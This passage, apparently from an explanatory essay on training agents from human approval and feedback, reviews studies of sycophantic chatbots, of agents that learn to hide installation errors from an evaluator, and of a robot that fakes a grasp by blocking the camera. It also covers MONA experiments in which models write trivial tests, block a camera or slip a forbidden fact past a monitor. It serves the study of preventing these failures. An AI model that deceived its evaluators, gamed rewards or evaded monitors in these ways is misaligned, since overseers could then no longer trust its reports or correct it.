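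### Approval over weeks

Later studies have compared users' approval with what happened next. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with the chatbot Claude. Conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs or hand over personal decisions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But the share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written for them. Many of these users said they regretted it. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

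This is what one would expect if people can't foresee a bad outcome but recognise it when it arrives. However, the researchers identified the bad outcomes partly by expressions of regret, so low ratings in those cases are unsurprising. They also couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a different reply.

Randomised experiments avoid some of these problems. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with an AI system that either affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. People who used the affirming version rated it as more helpful and felt better after talking to it. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral version (5.51 against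 5.70 on a 7-point scale), and no better at recognising the limits of their own views. In a separate study, 500 people briefly tried all three versions, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one. The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure. The researchers also chose topics where uncritical support was likely to do harm.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 2,028 people that varied how strongly an AI system tried to form a relationship with its users. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, and the researchers found no benefit to emotional or social health. A developer who collected ratings only on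 the first day would have overestimated how much people would like these versions a month later.

Immediate approval doesn't always mislead. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), the chatbot that helped people set goals also got the best ratings when people were asked how willing they were to recommend what they had used. It averaged 6.83 at first, compared with 4.73 for the control condition, but its advantage was smaller two weeks later.

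Sometimes there may be little lasting effect for a trainer to predict. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. About 75% later said they had followed its advice, but after two to three weeks their well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted about hobbies.

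### When a forecast is good enough

One could reply that people make decisions with delayed consequences all the time, and that a trainer's forecasts need only be good enough to rank the better action first. The evidence supports this reply best for tasks with quick results in familiar surroundings. In Tetris, a trainer can see immediately whether a piece has left a hole. The raters in the DeepMind study judged ordinary household tasks, and agents trained on their marks were nearly as successful as people.

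In the chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues, helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, and this comparison stayed stable over the month. People may therefore be better at judging whether an answer is useful than whether they will go on enjoying a companion. But stable ratings can still be wrong, and the trial didn't check them against how useful the answers turned out to be.

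Reversible steps limit the harm from a wrong forecast, though they don't make the forecast more accurate. In the errand, the agent loses 2 points for each step in the wrong direction, and the trainer can change the feedback before the next one. An agent that drops a tissue roll can pick it up again, but a person who sends a hurtful message can't take it back. None of these experiments varied reversibility separately from speed and familiarity, so they don't show how much it contributes.

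The reply is weakest when an agent can influence what the trainer expects. Shopping for a television is a familiar task, and the result came within minutes, yet people's immediate ratings still didn't show which chatbot was worse.

### What waiting costs

A trainer who can't forecast reliably could wait and judge the result instead, but this means giving fewer judgements. The 5.1 million marks in the DeepMind study came from about 365,000 episodes, so one judgement per episode would have provided about a fourteenth as much feedback. An agent working on a year-long project would get one judgement, at the end of the year.

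Waiting for only part of the outcome is a compromise. Liang and colleagues proved that if an evaluator sees the first *N* steps after the interaction, the estimated difference in value between two policies is off by at most

γ^(*N*+1)(*r*_max − *r*_min)/(1 − γ)

where *r*_max and *r*_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error can be as large as 36 after 100 steps but only 0.65 after 500. At γ = 0.999, getting it below 1 takes nearly 7,000 steps. The more the distant future matters, the longer the trainer has to wait.

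A late verdict also doesn't show which steps deserve the credit. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of asking which moves won a game of Go. In the errand, suppose the agent takes a step to the right, then turns round, fetches the key and opens the door. A trainer who says only "success" has approved the wasted step along with the rest.

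The agent can work out which steps deserve credit by comparing many attempts, but longer tasks require more attempts. In the earlier job, each sloppy step loses 0.2 points. Suppose the agent chooses at random between careful and sloppy work at every step, and the trainer reports only the total. To find out whether care matters on the first step, the agent compares the average total of attempts that started carefully with the average of those that started sloppily. The random choices on all the other steps add noise to this comparison. Reducing its standard error to 0.1, half the true difference, takes about 36 attempts if the job has ten steps and about 4,000 if it has 1,000, though more sophisticated methods can do better. A trainer who recognises careful work could show the agent that care matters by judging one step of each kind.

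Leike and colleagues nevertheless prefer feedback on outcomes, because they expect an agent trained on action values or advantages to be limited by what its trainer knows about doing the task. They base this preference on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Trainers who know something about the right steps can still add that knowledge as shaping.

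A trainer who waits to judge the result doesn't need foresight, but the agent then needs many attempts. This works well in a board game, where attempts are quick and a loss does no harm, but poorly when each attempt takes a year or can go irreversibly wrong. Judging by results may also reward an agent for reaching a good-looking result through steps the trainer would have rejected. And waiting doesn't help with facts that the trainer can't see even afterwards.

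## What if the goal depends on something the trainer cannot see?

When the trainer can't see everything the agent does, the feedback depends on what the trainer believes happened. Memory also matters, because something that was visible a minute ago may have left no trace in the current view.

There are three separate problems here. The trainer may be unable to see a fact that matters, such as whether the agent is carrying the key. The agent may be unable to sense that fact, even if the trainer can see it. Or the goal may depend on what happened earlier, even if the trainer and the agent can both see everything about the present. For an example of the third, suppose the corridor has no key and the door is unlocked, but the agent should check that the window in cell 0 is shut before it leaves. Checking a shut window changes nothing in the corridor, so when the agent reaches cell 4, even a complete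 description of the corridor doesn't show whether it should leave or turn back.

### The errand with the key out of sight

On the errand's best route, the agent crosses cell 2 twice, going left the first time and right the second. Suppose the trainer can see the key and gives the exact *Q*\* as feedback, but the agent can sense only its position. Its TAMER model then has to predict just one number for going left in cell 2 and one for going right.

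| Action in cell 2 | Feedback without the key | Feedback with the key | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Right | 2 | 8 | 5 |

If the trainer has judged all four cases equally often, the least-squares prediction for both actions is the average, 5. More feedback of the same kind doesn't break the tie, and neither does advantage feedback, which averages −1 for both.

No fixed choice works in cell 2. An agent that always goes left there never reaches the door, and one that always goes right never gets the key. An agent that tosses a coin to choose a direction in each of the three middle cells, and turns round at the ends, eventually opens the door, but takes 28 steps on average instead of six.

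One bit of memory solves both this problem and the window problem. If the model's input includes whether the agent has been in cell 0, the 4 and the 6 belong to different situations, as do the 2 and the 8. The agent can then take the best route without sensing the key.

The trainer has to keep track as well. Suppose the trainer again watches through a camera that doesn't show the key, and thinks the agent has it with probability *q*. The trainer's expected values in cell 2 are

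left: 4 + 2*q*  right: 2 + 6*q*

so left looks better whenever *q* is below one half. A trainer who has watched from the start has a *q* of 0 before the pickup and 1 after it, and so gives the right feedback. A trainer who judges each camera image on its own has the same *q* both times and favours the same direction both times. The agent's memory is no use then, because the feedback it has to learn from doesn't vary with the key.

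### When memory gives only a probability

Remembering a visit to cell 0 is enough only if the agent always picks up the key there. If its gripper succeeds four times out of five, the agent should leave cell 0 thinking it has the key with probability 0.8, and lower this to 0 if the door then stays shut. A probability for each possible hidden state, given everything observed so far, is called a belief. The expected reward for an action *a* under a belief *b* is

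*r*(*b*, *a*) = Σ *b*(*s*) *r*(*s*, *a*), summed over the possible states *s*

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses a learner that infers such beliefs from an imperfect model of the world, then learns a reward function from people's comparisons of whole runs. As in cell 2, two histories can end in the same observation but call for different beliefs, and a reward model without memory can't distinguish them.

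They proved a bound on the error in the learned reward. One part of the bound comes from limited feedback and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of comparisons. Another part comes from the learner's mistaken beliefs, and more comparisons don't directly reduce it. In simulations with up to 50,000 comparisons, additional feedback helped, but less accurate beliefs generally led to a larger error for the same amount of feedback. Asking the trainer for more judgements therefore doesn't make up for a learner's mistaken beliefs about the situation each judgement was about.

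Their guarantee that mistaken beliefs won't get steadily worse over time applies only when the same action from any two hidden states has some chance of leading to the same next state. The errand doesn't meet this condition, since an agent that has the key keeps it. But the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and one bit of memory is still enough for the errand. They also assume that the person's comparisons reflect correct beliefs, so their results don't cover a trainer who is wrong about what the agent did.

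### The hand in front of the object

A well-known example of that problem comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. The researchers trained agents to maximise a reward function learned from people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The method worked well on many simulated robot tasks and Atari games.

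OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators saw a flat image and couldn't judge depth. The robot could learn this without any notion of an evaluator, because positions that looked like a grasp earned more reward, and some of them were presumably easier to reach than a real grasp.

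The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge. Showing the trainer more is the most direct remedy, but somebody first had to notice that the robot was missing the object. The lines also help only with depth and wouldn't show, for example, how hard the hand was squeezing.

Longer clips wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because a hand in front of an object can look the same in a minute of video as in a second. Short clips are a limitation, however, when the goal depends on history. The learned reward in the 2017 experiments depended only on the current observation and action or, in the Atari games, on the last four frames. Christiano and colleagues suggested that when the agent sees only part of the situation, a neural network with memory could compute the reward from the whole sequence of observations.

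### Two ways to look better than the best policy

How common should such failures be? Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave a general answer for an evaluator who compares complete runs but sees only part of each. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and prefers the run with the higher expected return under that belief. The learning program wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything. With unlimited feedback, it therefore ends up maximising the apparent return,

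*G*_obs = Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) *G*(*s*), summed over the possible runs *s*

where *o* is what the evaluator observed, *B*(*s* | *o*) is the probability the evaluator gives to run *s* after observing *o*, and *G*(*s*) is the run's true return.

When the policy that looks best to the evaluator is not actually the best, it has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return. Its apparent return minus its true return must therefore be larger than the best policy's. On average, this difference equals how much the evaluator overestimates runs minus how much they underestimate them. So the policy that looks best must cause more overestimation than the best policy, less underestimation, or both.

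Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for the case with more overestimation, because the policy gains approval by looking better than it is. They use "overjustification" for the case with less underestimation, because the policy sacrifices true return to make its work look as good as it is. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, but it doesn't assume any intention to deceive.

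In one of their examples, an agent installs software on a person's computer, and the person sees only the log. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1 point. The agent can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Trying to install CUDA is worth 10 points if it works and −5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log, but a hidden failure is worse for the person, at −6 points. A success appears in the log either way.

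Suppose the installation works half the time. When the log shows only the driver, the person thinks the agent is as likely to have stopped there (a total of 1 point) as to have hidden a failure (a total of −5). The person therefore values such a log at −2, the average of the two, while a log with a visible failure is worth −4.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | Apparent value |
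|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training on this person's feedback produces an agent that hides errors, even though the person suspects a hidden failure half the time. Logging errors would look better to them only if they suspected a hidden failure more than five times out of six. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated feedback with different levels of suspicion, the agents' behaviour changed at exactly the level the theory predicted.

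But more suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose the CUDA installation works only one time in ten, and the person is 90% sure that a log with nothing after the driver conceals a failure. The best policy is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1, but the person values it at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5, and the person values it correctly. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show the person that it isn't hiding anything, which is called overjustification.

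The person needs an accurate idea of how this agent behaves. Lang and colleagues note that if the person knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true returns would be equal on average. For instance, a person who knew that the agent hid every failure would value its policy at 3.0. But an agent's policy changes during training, and the person has to infer it from the same incomplete logs.

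These results concern comparisons of whole runs, but a trainer who judges single steps can make the same mistakes each time they give feedback. A trainer might well punish the agent for suppressing its error messages if they saw that step, but would have no reason to if they saw only the resulting log.

### Allowing for what the evaluator believed

So far, the learning program has assumed that the evaluator is judging what really happened. It could instead assume that the evaluator is judging what they *thought* happened. In the robot hand example, it would then count the approval as evidence that people like grasping, rather than that they like hands in front of objects.

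Lang and colleagues worked out how much of the true return a program could recover this way if it knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Two return functions produce the same feedback if, apart from a constant, their difference averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation. For example, a trainer who always thinks the agent in cell 2 is as likely to have the key as not will value going left at 5. This fits the true values of 4 without the key and 6 with it, but taken alone it would fit 9 and 1 equally well. Feedback determines the true return, up to a constant, only if no reward on states can produce such a difference.

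In the CUDA example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so feedback still reveals only an average value for the two cases. A program could assign a very high value to success with suppressed messages, and the agent would again learn to suppress them.

Another of their examples has no such ambiguity. The agent installs the programming language Python and can then install the NumPy package, which by default leaves no message in the log if the installation succeeds. The person can't tell a silent success from an agent that stopped after Python. But feedback on the other logs determines the value of stopping, and combining that with the person's average for the two cases gives the value of a silent success.

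Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four simulated settings where ordinary training led to the wrong policy. The correction produced the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of these successes to luck because the feedback was still ambiguous. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered return.

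Finding out what people believe is the hard part, because nobody who reads a log assigns probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe people's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, simple or insecure. In one of their examples, an evaluator scores four pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one. Since the evaluator never knowingly judges a flaw, the feedback is compatible with a return function that rewards flaws. Adding a piece of code with a flaw that the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity, even if the evaluator still misses the first flaw.

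Feedback can therefore be useful even when some of it rests on a mistake. But the learner has to know which features the evaluator thought each piece of code had, including where the evaluator was wrong. Lang and Forré suggest estimating this with large pretrained models. Their analysis is theoretical, so it is unclear how well this would work with real evaluators.

### Scoring the whole episode

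When the trainer can see enough but the goal depends on the past, a simpler remedy is for the trainer to score the whole episode. In the window problem, the trainer would give a high score for leaving after checking the window and a low one for leaving without checking it. The trainer doesn't have to reward any particular step.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that gets one score at the end of each episode, on a scale with a fixed number of levels. They proved that with enough episodes, the agent's average shortfall from the best policy approaches zero. In their main test, an agent had 50 steps to collect three coins on an 8-by-8 grid and then reach a goal, while avoiding a dangerous cell. A program, rather than a person, gave the scores, which rose with each coin and were highest if the agent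 also reached the goal. The agent learned the task over 6,000 episodes, and replacing some scores with random ones slowed its learning.

The researchers had also solved part of the history problem in advance. They gave the learner a short list of features describing each episode, including whether the agent had picked up each coin, so the learner never had to discover that coins mattered. They also gave it the probabilities of where each move would lead.

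Elahi and colleagues' practical algorithm considers only policies that depend on the agent's current position. That can work for coins if some route collects them all without crossing itself, but the errand requires opposite moves in cell 2 at different times. Even accurate scores based on the whole episode would not give such an agent a good policy for the errand, because its choices can't depend on what it has already done. They mention policies with memory as an alternative but warn that finding a good one often takes too much computation when episodes are long.

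Judging whole episodes doesn't reveal hidden facts either. The evaluator in the CUDA example already compares complete logs, and the agent still learns to hide its errors. A final score helps with the errand only because the door won't open without the key, so the trainer can learn from the result what the camera didn't show.

### Writing the history into the goal

Another option is to write down which parts of the past matter. For the errand, a machine with three states is enough: "no key", "key" and "done". Entering cell 0 switches it from "no key" to "key". Entering cell 4 switches it from "key" to "done", but has no effect in the "no key" state. If the agent's input includes the machine's state as well as its position, the agent can distinguish being in cell 2 without the key from being there with it, and ordinary step-level feedback works again. For the window, the states would be "not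 checked", "checked" and "left".

*RLAF* (2025) uses a state machine of this kind to generate the preferences an agent learns from. It also proposes a version for agents that can't observe everything. The agent tracks what it believes about the hidden facts and how confident it is about which state the machine is in, and it gets a bonus for actions that should reduce its uncertainty. With an unreliable gripper, for instance, the bonus would favour checking for the key before walking to the door.

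State machines suit goals with a few clear milestones. If an agent has to do several things in any order, the machine needs a separate state for each combination the agent might have completed. Collecting three coins takes eight states, and collecting 20 takes more than a million. The machine also needs a reliable way to detect each event. A machine that switched to "grasped" whenever the camera image looked right would have made the same mistake as the people watching the robot hand. Whoever writes the machine also has to know what the milestones are.

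## Can step-level approval teach strategies the trainer does not understand?

Suppose the corridor in the key errand has a hidden passage. It starts behind a panel at the end of cell 0 and leads to the door in one step, but the trainer thinks the panel is an ordinary wall. The trainer's route takes six steps and earns a return of 4. An agent that fetched the key and then used the passage would take three steps and earn a return of 7.

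The trainer's feedback steers the agent away from the passage. When the agent is in cell 0 with the key, the trainer rates a step to the right at 6, which is what walking to the door is worth. Pushing against the panel is really worth 9, but the trainer expects the agent to bump into a wall and waste a step, and so rates the push at 5. A TAMER agent therefore always goes right. Even if it went through the passage by accident, it would learn only that pushing gets a 5, as long as the trainer judges the push before seeing what it does. A far-sighted agent that explored and learned from the errand's own rewards would eventually find the passage and keep using it.

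Now suppose the passage runs through a neighbour's greenhouse, and each trip breaks glass that the trainer would count as a loss of 20. The errand's rewards don't include the glass, so the far-sighted agent still takes the passage and collects 7 points, though the route is worth −13 to the trainer. The myopic agent stays in the corridor and earns 4 because the trainer sees no point in pushing against a wall, even if the trainer doesn't foresee the damage.

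Not knowing about the passage thus leaves the trainer 3 points worse off if it is harmless and 17 points better off if it isn't. With these numbers, the trainer is better off with the myopic agent whenever the chance of damage is above 15%. But nobody can estimate that chance for a strategy nobody has thought of.

### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, Paul Christiano, later the first author of the experiments that included the grasping robot, proposed building "approval-directed agents", which would take whichever action their human overseer would rate most highly. Byrnes (2026) explains the appeal in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*. An agent that tries to maximise a person's future verdict has a reason to deceive or brainwash that person, because a brainwashed person will give it top marks. If the agent instead relies on the person's current judgment of its plan,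 a plan to brainwash them gets a low score and the agent drops it.

Byrnes compares this to someone who takes pride in being honest. They would love the approval of a person they admire, but wouldn't trick that person into thinking they are honest, even if they were sure it would work, because imagining what the person would think of the trick puts them off.

The drawback is that the overseer's judgement becomes part of how the agent decides, so what the overseer knows limits what the agent can do. In an example from Byrnes, an AI system inventing new nanotechnology considers an experiment that the overseer can't evaluate because they don't understand its description. A person would also have far too many plans to check, so the system would need a learned imitation of the overseer, which might make mistakes the real overseer wouldn't. Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved either problem.

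Leike and colleagues described a similar limit in 2018, using TAMER and COACH as examples of myopic learning. A person who can't do a backflip can still use these methods to teach one by rewarding the movements that lead to it. But the person has to work out which movements deserve credit and is responsible for avoiding bad long-term consequences.

### How MONA divides up the foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used this limit as a safeguard in *MONA*. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. The researchers call it multi-step if it needs at least two steps that achieve nothing separately, such as disabling a camera and then misbehaving out of its sight. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing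 it and changing the reward, but MONA is for cases where nobody notices it.

A MONA agent chooses

*a* = argmax [*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)]

where *r*ᴵ is the task's own reward for this step, and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the second term would be the value of the next state, which the agent learns from what actually happens later. MONA agents can therefore carry out long plans, but the foresight has to come from the overseer.

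The first term makes MONA less restrictive than TAMER. A MONA agent that received the errand's own rewards would learn to use the passage after one accidental trip, because the 10 points for the door arrive on the same step. If the passage instead took two steps, with a chamber halfway along, the route would return 6, still better than the trainer's 4. But entering the chamber would bring only the usual −1 plus the approval for bumping into a wall, so the agent would go right instead. MONA therefore keeps agents away from strategies that are rewarded only after the current step, unless the overseer can see why they are useful.

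Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the agent's incentives, using a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that its training takes into account. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. In MONA, they run only through the state that the step produces, the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, but it gains nothing by making later approval easier to get.

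The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent won't hack. The researchers point out that an agent might take the first step of a hack because it happens to look good to the overseer, and the last step because it earns immediate reward. An agent might also have acquired goals of its own that lead it to hack even without a reward.

The designer can also choose a compromise between MONA and ordinary training. With a horizon of *M* steps, the agent maximises the task's own rewards over those steps plus the approval at the end:

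*r*ᴵ₁ + *r*ᴵ₂ + … + *r*ᴵ_*M* + *r*ᴬ

Unlike a discount factor, this method completely ignores rewards after the cut-off. With a two-step horizon, the agent would find the passage with the chamber, because going through the passage scores 8 and going right twice scores 6. It would do so whether or not a greenhouse was in the way. A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and more likely to hack, but not always. In a small counterexample from the same paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

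### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but the researchers didn't tell it to consider how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model could already solve problems like these, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

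The researchers trained the model both ways with the same scores. In ordinary training, a good score for the program also reinforced the choice of tests, and in MONA it didn't. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was cheating. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better, held-out tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

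The podcaster Filan (2025) questioned this result in an interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper. An easy test is just as correct as a thorough one, so if approval depends only on correctness, a MONA agent has no reason to avoid easy tests. Lindner thought the main explanation was that the model scoring the tests also slightly favoured thorough ones, without having been told to. The team hadn't tried scoring the tests on correctness alone.

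Ordinary training used the same scorer, so the scorer's preferences can't explain the difference between the two methods. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests, and the scorer's slight preference for good tests was then enough to produce them. Lindner expects human overseers to have similar preferences, because the preparations for a hack usually look odd. That is plausible when the preparation is ten copies of one test, but less plausible when it looks like normal work.

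MONA didn't prevent cheating within a single step. The model could still write a program that listed the expected answer to each test. The length penalty was meant to discourage this. In another experiment, on loan decisions, ordinary training taught the model to slip a forbidden fact about the applicant past a monitor, but MONA did not.

The camera experiment used a grid world in which an agent had up to 50 steps to push one of two boxes into a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Agents with a long horizon learned to do this, while the MONA agent, with a horizon of one step, pushed in a single box as intended.

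The researchers then added random errors to the approval, which they had calculated from a policy that already did the task properly. With larger errors, agents with short horizons failed more often and had to do more of their own planning. Even with large errors, there was some horizon at which agents performed well without hacking. When the researchers removed the approval, agents again needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but they were less prone to hacking than agents with very noisy approval.

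These results suggest that approval can be useful even when it is inaccurate. However, the errors were independent random noise, whereas a trainer who misunderstands a task makes errors that are all biased in the same direction.

Another possibility is that MONA agents never come across the hack. To test this, the researchers started one agent with a policy that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, the agent unlearned the trick in about as many training steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, not only what the agent tries.

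Neither experiment shows an overseer teaching a strategy they didn't understand. The approval in the camera task came from a policy that could already perform it, and the programming problems were simple.

### When the approval is learned

A real overseer can't supply perfect approval for every step, so a program would have to learn to predict it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this in the camera task. Heath trained two simple models on examples to predict whether a step would lead to the intended behaviour or to hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

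| Training | Hacked | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they aren't an independent replication. The agent in the third row avoided hacking but usually failed at the task. It had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath also ran most settings only once.

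Heath warns that an agent too weak to do the task may also be too weak to cheat. With more training, the agent might have learned to do the task or to block the camera. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe, but it does show that an absence of hacking means little unless the agent can also do the task.

### Six ways to arrive at an approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of constructing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table's right-hand column applies them to the hidden passage, assuming that the agent learns only from approval and that it tries the panel at some point.

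| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Does the agent learn to use the passage? |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task themselves after this step | No |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | Only if the overseer works out where the panel leads |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | If the predictor knows about the passage |
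| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator or the real environment, and scores the result | Yes, if the passage is there |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator, and scores the result | Yes, if the simulator includes the passage |
| Waits for the real outcome and calculates what ordinary training would | Yes |

An agent that learns to use the passage will use it even if this breaks glass, unless whoever scores the outcome notices the damage. At the bottom of the list, MONA is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, because the overseer doesn't need to be able to carry out the whole plan.

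They also showed how a sensible-looking method can fail. In the loan task, the agent wrote a summary of each application, and a frozen copy of the model made a decision based on it. The agent's approval was the score for that decision. Because this approval depended on an outcome, the hack returned, even though the agent was still maximising only its immediate approval. The agent learned to hint at the forbidden fact through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy's decisions changed accordingly.

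This makes it harder to combine MONA with hindsight feedback. Simulated outcomes can help evaluators recognise a misleading chatbot, but they also mean that a hidden hack can be rewarded for the result it produces. Farquhar and colleagues think that for future systems with superhuman abilities, it will be safer to judge steps in advance and find other ways to deal with single steps that are misleading.

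### The argument against myopic training

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that overseers can't avoid this problem merely by judging in advance, because they then have to imagine the outcome. Filan retells one of Ngo's examples, in which an AI system writes a book one paragraph at a time, and the book will turn into propaganda for AI. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the rest, and approves the paragraph, either because the imagined propaganda is convincing or because the overseer sees only that the book will sell. The system then gains approval for a plan for the whole book, although its training covered only the first paragraph.

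If the overseer's predictions are detailed enough to teach the agent a complicated plan, they may also include the manipulation. Making them vague enough to leave it out may also make them too vague to teach the plan.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that short-sightedness itself makes an agent safe. Let *M*(*s*, *a*) be any set of approvals, and define a reward

*R*(*s*, *a*) = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ max *M*(*s*′, *a*′)

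where *s*′ is the state that follows and the maximum is over the actions available there (0 if the task is over). A far-sighted agent that maximises this reward chooses the same actions as a myopic agent that maximises *M*. In the errand, the approval for the first step left is 4 and the best approval in cell 1 is 5, so *R* is 4 − 5 = −1, the usual cost of a step.

But the calculation also shows that using the trainer's predictions in place of observed outcomes protects the agent in the corridor. For pushing against the panel, *R* is 5 − 0 = 5, because the push opens the door and ends the task. Walking to the door earns −1 three times and then 9, for a total of 6. A far-sighted agent with these rewards would therefore ignore the passage too. A myopic agent is just a convenient way to use predictions in place of outcomes.

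Myopic training has a practical advantage when the trainer makes an isolated mistake. If a trainer wrongly gives 100 points for waiting in cell 3, a far-sighted agent will head for cell 3 from anywhere in the corridor and wait there forever. A myopic agent will get stuck only if its route passes through cell 3. But myopic training doesn't help when the trainer has a mistaken belief that affects many approvals at once, such as thinking that the door is unlocked.

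Lindner agreed with Filan that the best possible policy under myopic training might still include a long-term hack, but doubted that training would lead an agent to that policy. Training reinforces what the agent has tried, and the early steps of a hack usually get less approval than ordinary work. An agent would persist through those steps only if it were already planning the hack.

Filan countered with a deliberately far-fetched story. An AI system makes chemicals, and one of them happens to make its overseer pleasantly woozy. The overseer expects to feel good and approve later, so they approve now. The system then has a reason to make the next chemical slightly stronger. The overseer approves each step immediately, so the system doesn't have to plan anything. Lindner did not object to the story, but thought that an overseer who saw a prediction of this before taking the chemical would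 be more suspicious than one who had already taken it.

According to the interview, approval can fail when an overseer correctly predicts that a step will lead to a high reward but not how the agent will get it. Filan gives the example of a new corporate structure that seems certain to make a profit, where the overseer hasn't noticed that the reasons are shady. An overseer who doesn't realise that the step will lead to a high reward has no special reason to approve it, and one who sees that the reward will come from cheating will disapprove.

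Lindner thinks someone who can predict a result that well will usually see how it comes about. That seems least convincing when an agent delegates. A manager who hires a capable contractor may be confident that the work will get done but have no idea how. Lindner accepts that a prediction market could fail in the same way, since some traders might spot the hack and bet on the high reward without anyone telling the overseer why.

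### Judging a plan and making one

The argument that approval can teach an agent more than the trainer's own skills rests on the idea that judging a plan is easier than making one. Lindner told Filan about often recognising a student's research proposal as excellent, but knowing that they wouldn't have thought of it themselves. An agent that learned from such judgements could become better at research than its overseer.

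Farquhar and colleagues prove a modest version of this. Suppose the approval for each step is the return the trainer would expect if they took over afterwards. An agent that maximises the immediate reward plus this approval will do at least as well as the trainer from every state.

Suppose the trainer in the errand knows the way but tosses a coin at every step and moves only if it comes up heads. The six moves then take 12 steps on average, so the trainer's own expected return is −2. If the trainer takes over after the agent's first step from cell 2, moving left is worth −1, waiting is worth −3 and moving right is worth −5. The agent therefore moves left, and by the same reasoning it never waits in any cell. It earns 4, although the trainer has never walked the route without waiting and has only judged how well they would do from each cell.

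This agent is better than its trainer because it combines the trainer's judgements more consistently than the trainer acts on them, but it still walks past the panel because the trainer's judgement of the panel is wrong. A trainer with good judgement can improve how an agent carries out a known strategy, or pick out a good idea among many, and still fail to recognise a good idea that looks pointless.

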